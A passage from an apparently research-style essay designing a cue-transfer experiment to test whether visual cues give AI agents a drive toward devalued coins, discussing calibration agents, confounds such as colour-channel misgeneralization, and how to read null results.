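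Their agent would therefore be a useful example of the belief account. However, it chooses whether to eat, so it could leave a food worth −1 in the tray. The effect of that food's cue should then disappear but not reverse. In the proposed grid world, the agent cannot refuse a coin that lands on its square.

The test also needs an agent with a built-in drive. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, provide a starting point. Four simulated agents search a building for a radio beacon. Gates, which often lead to a clear signal, serve as good cues, and areas without GPS serve as bad ones. The agents score each possible move as

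score = Q + β × bonus

where Q is the learned value of the move and β sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is positive for a move into a gate and negative for a move into an area without GPS. Shan and colleagues made it depend on the move because adding the same bonus to every move would leave the choice unchanged. Averaged over 40 runs, agents with the bonus learned to find the beacon sooner than those that relied on Q alone. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, report a similar benefit over 60 runs.

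Both papers refer to Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, but neither includes a transfer test. The agents met the cues while they were learning to move, and Shan and colleagues assumed that the agents already knew what the cues meant. Entering a gate also earned 8 points that counted towards Q, so the agents could have learned to head for gates without any bonus. An experimenter could test this by freezing the weights, setting β to 0 and checking whether gates still attracted the agents.

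To adapt this design as a calibration agent for the switch room, the experimenter would train a planner without a cue bonus, then add a fixed bonus to the coin switch whenever stripes are showing. If the bonus is 1.2 in log-odds, the analysis should recover that value in all four columns of the table. Shan and colleagues' agents also choose less randomly as their battery runs down, which would magnify the effects of both Q and the bonus. If devaluation changed an agent's randomness similarly, d would also seem to change. The experimenter should therefore estimate b separately for each copy, using its choices when waves are on the wall.

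For cues that predict something unpleasant, *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes simulated agents with a built-in Pavlovian tendency to avoid danger. The influence of this tendency depends on how uncertain the agent is. Seeing a pattern beside the switches for the first time might make such an agent more uncertain, so even the neutral waves could change its behaviour.

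Most of these agents work with tables or simple sums, but the agents researchers want to understand often work from images. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that navigates by sight. The robot combines a habitual intention, computed from what it sees, with a goal-directed one, computed from an image of its goal, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. An experimenter could devalue an outcome by replacing the goal image and could read off the weight of each intention in every choice.

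### The argument for a drive, premise by premise

Suppose the experiment works and stripes make agents press the coin switch even when coins are worthless. The argument that the stripes produced a drive would be:

1. The stripes changed the agent's choice.
2. Training had not linked the stripes to pressing the coin switch.
3. The stripes did not change what the agent expected each switch to produce.
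4. The effect persisted after coins had lost their value.
5. Therefore, the stripes produced a drive.

Every step is open to objections.

**Did the meaning of the stripes change the choice?** An agent may respond to a visual feature that no person would notice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on simple mazes, many of them to reach a yellow line. When the mazes instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, most of these agents went to the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. But when the line was green, many went to the line. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Some agents had learned to find the line mainly through the red channel and others mainly through the green, depending only on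 the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its training mazes.

Stripes could similarly share a colour channel with the coin switch, so that an agent partly mistakes one for the other. Drawing all four patterns with the same amounts of the same colours would reduce this risk, and swapping their roles would show how much of it remains. The results also need to hold across many seeds. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seed, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several with preferences that no other agent shared.

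The agent never pressed a switch while stripes were showing, but the two could still be linked through coins. If coins came just before presses in training, the stripes could trigger pressing by activating the agent's representation of a coin. Ending each training trial as soon as something drops would prevent this.

Response priming could also work backwards, from the thought of a coin to the switch that used to produce it. Networks may not do this easily. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained a network on 20,000 facts of the form "X contains Y" and on the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The network recalled the facts in the direction it had learned and could reverse a fact given in its context, but it scored close to zero when it had to produce the 200 missing reversals from memory. A network that has learned "this switch, then a coin" may likewise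 fail to get from the coin back to the switch. A planner does not need this backward step, because it can predict the result of each switch in turn.

This makes priming less likely in agents whose knowledge is in their weights, but not in a language model that has the training record in its input. A better test would add a new way to get coins. For example, the agent could learn by watching another agent that pulling a rope releases coins, and then be tested with the switches out of reach. Priming gives the agent no reason to pull a rope it has never pulled, but a drive to get coins does. The ring cue helps for a similar reason. Neither switch has ever produced a ring, so a ring should not remind the agent of either one.

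**Did expectations stay the same?** The agent learned to predict what it will see, so the experimenter can read its prediction for the coin switch with waves on the wall and then with stripes. If p(coin) is 0.5 both times and p(gem) has not changed either, the belief account seems to fail. However, the part of the network that chooses actions may not use these predictions. To check, the experimenter could show the stripes while holding the internal prediction of coins at the level it had with waves. If the stripes still shift the agent's choices towards the coin switch, a change in that prediction is not the cause.

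A deeper objection is that some agents may have no separate expectations to measure. *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) describes a small network that receives a cue and a motivation signal and produces a single number, the value of the present moment. That number doesn't separate how likely an outcome is from how motivated the network is to get it. A trained agent could similarly take in the stripes and the switch and produce one score for pressing. p, v and d would then be the experimenter's description of its choices, with no counterparts inside the agent.

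This objection weakens the argument but does not make the experiment pointless, because a cue-triggered drive does not require a separate part of the agent that does the wanting. If the agent has no prediction of coins, it is trivially true that its expectations did not change. The network is also scoring a combination it has not encountered before, so part of any change may be error. Swapping the roles of the patterns removes errors that depend on how a pattern looks, but not errors that depend on the value the network has learned to give it.

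To check that the devaluation worked, the experimenter should repeat the consumption test in the switch room with each pattern on the wall. Suppose the agent takes the gem when it sees waves but the coin when it sees stripes. Seeing stripes may make the agent expect 1 point for a coin again, because coins were worth 1 point when it learned about stripes. But a drive to get coins could produce the same choice. The agent's prediction of points helps distinguish these explanations. If it predicts 1 point for the coin, the devaluation has failed in the presence of stripes. If it predicts 0 and takes the coin anyway, a drive is more plausible.

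Even if every check succeeds, the argument for a drive works by ruling out other explanations, and there may be one that nobody has thought of. A language model might also be imitating published transfer experiments, so the experimenter needs a told copy here too.

The conclusion would be more convincing if other predictions that could have failed also held. An agent with a drive worth 0.3 points should sacrifice up to about 0.3 points for a worthless coin while stripes are showing, and no more than usual once they are gone. It should also pull the rope. Failing the rope test would not rule out a drive, because the agent may not have learned anything by watching.

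### What a null result would mean

In a first attempt, the stripes will most likely have no effect on the agent's behavior, and in many agents this result would not be evidence about drives. For example, an agent that consists only of a policy network cannot learn in the cue room that coins follow the stripes. Its moves have no effect there and the experimenter has switched off the updates to its choices, so nothing changes its weights.

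Training the agent to predict what it sees gives it a chance to learn about the cues, but it may not use that knowledge when it acts. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with agents in mazes that each contained 20 objects. They trained the agents to go to 15 of the objects but never to the other five, which the agents passed many times. The training also made the agents reconstruct what they saw, so they could not ignore the five. When the researchers named one of these five as the goal, the agents did much worse than with the familiar 15, and some of their successes may have come from wandering. In the classic experiments that inspired this one, rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and later rushed to the food or water once they needed it.

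The agents did better when Lampinen and colleagues gave them memories of earlier episodes containing the relevant information, but still far worse than with the familiar objects. The memories helped much less if training had never required the agents to use something from earlier in the same episode. A transfer test may therefore work only if the agent has first practiced using what it passively observes. The experimenter could provide this practice with unrelated tasks, such as watching where a ball rolls and later fetching it. Rewarding the agent for following cues to switches would invalidate the test, because the agent would then have learned transfer as a strategy for earning points.

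A network can also represent a cue clearly without the cue having much effect on its choices. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) examined language models that played simple games after reading a short cue that favoured one action. The models' internal activity clearly distinguished the cues. But adding the cue to a statistical model that predicted choices from the structure of each game improved its predictions only modestly, by about 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The size of the payoffs mattered more. If stripes had no effect on pressing, they would therefore be worth testing again when coins and gems have nearly the same value, because a weak effect could then change the choice.

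For a null result to count against a drive, the agent should predict a coin when it sees stripes, adjust its pressing when coins lose value, and use the patterns in some other task, such as choosing which of two chutes to stand under. The same analysis should detect the built-in bonus in the calibration agent. If the effect of stripes in the tested agents then lay between, say, −0.1 and 0.1 in log-odds, their cues probably produced no specific drive of any importance. The experimenter would have to test the ring cue in the same way before ruling out a general drive.

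Even that would be little evidence against shard theory, because shards are supposed to form around actions that led to a reward, and nothing the agent does in the cue room leads to a coin. The experimenter could therefore add a version in which the agent earns coins while stripes are showing, by some action it cannot perform in the switch room, such as pushing a block onto a plate. Rescorla's nose-poke cues worked in much the same way. The stripes would still have no trained link to the switch, but they would now be a real sign that acting earns coins, so the agent would have better grounds for expecting a coin from the coin switch as well. The version with both coins and gems at 0 would then matter most, because a higher chance of getting a worthless coin still gives the agent no reason to press.
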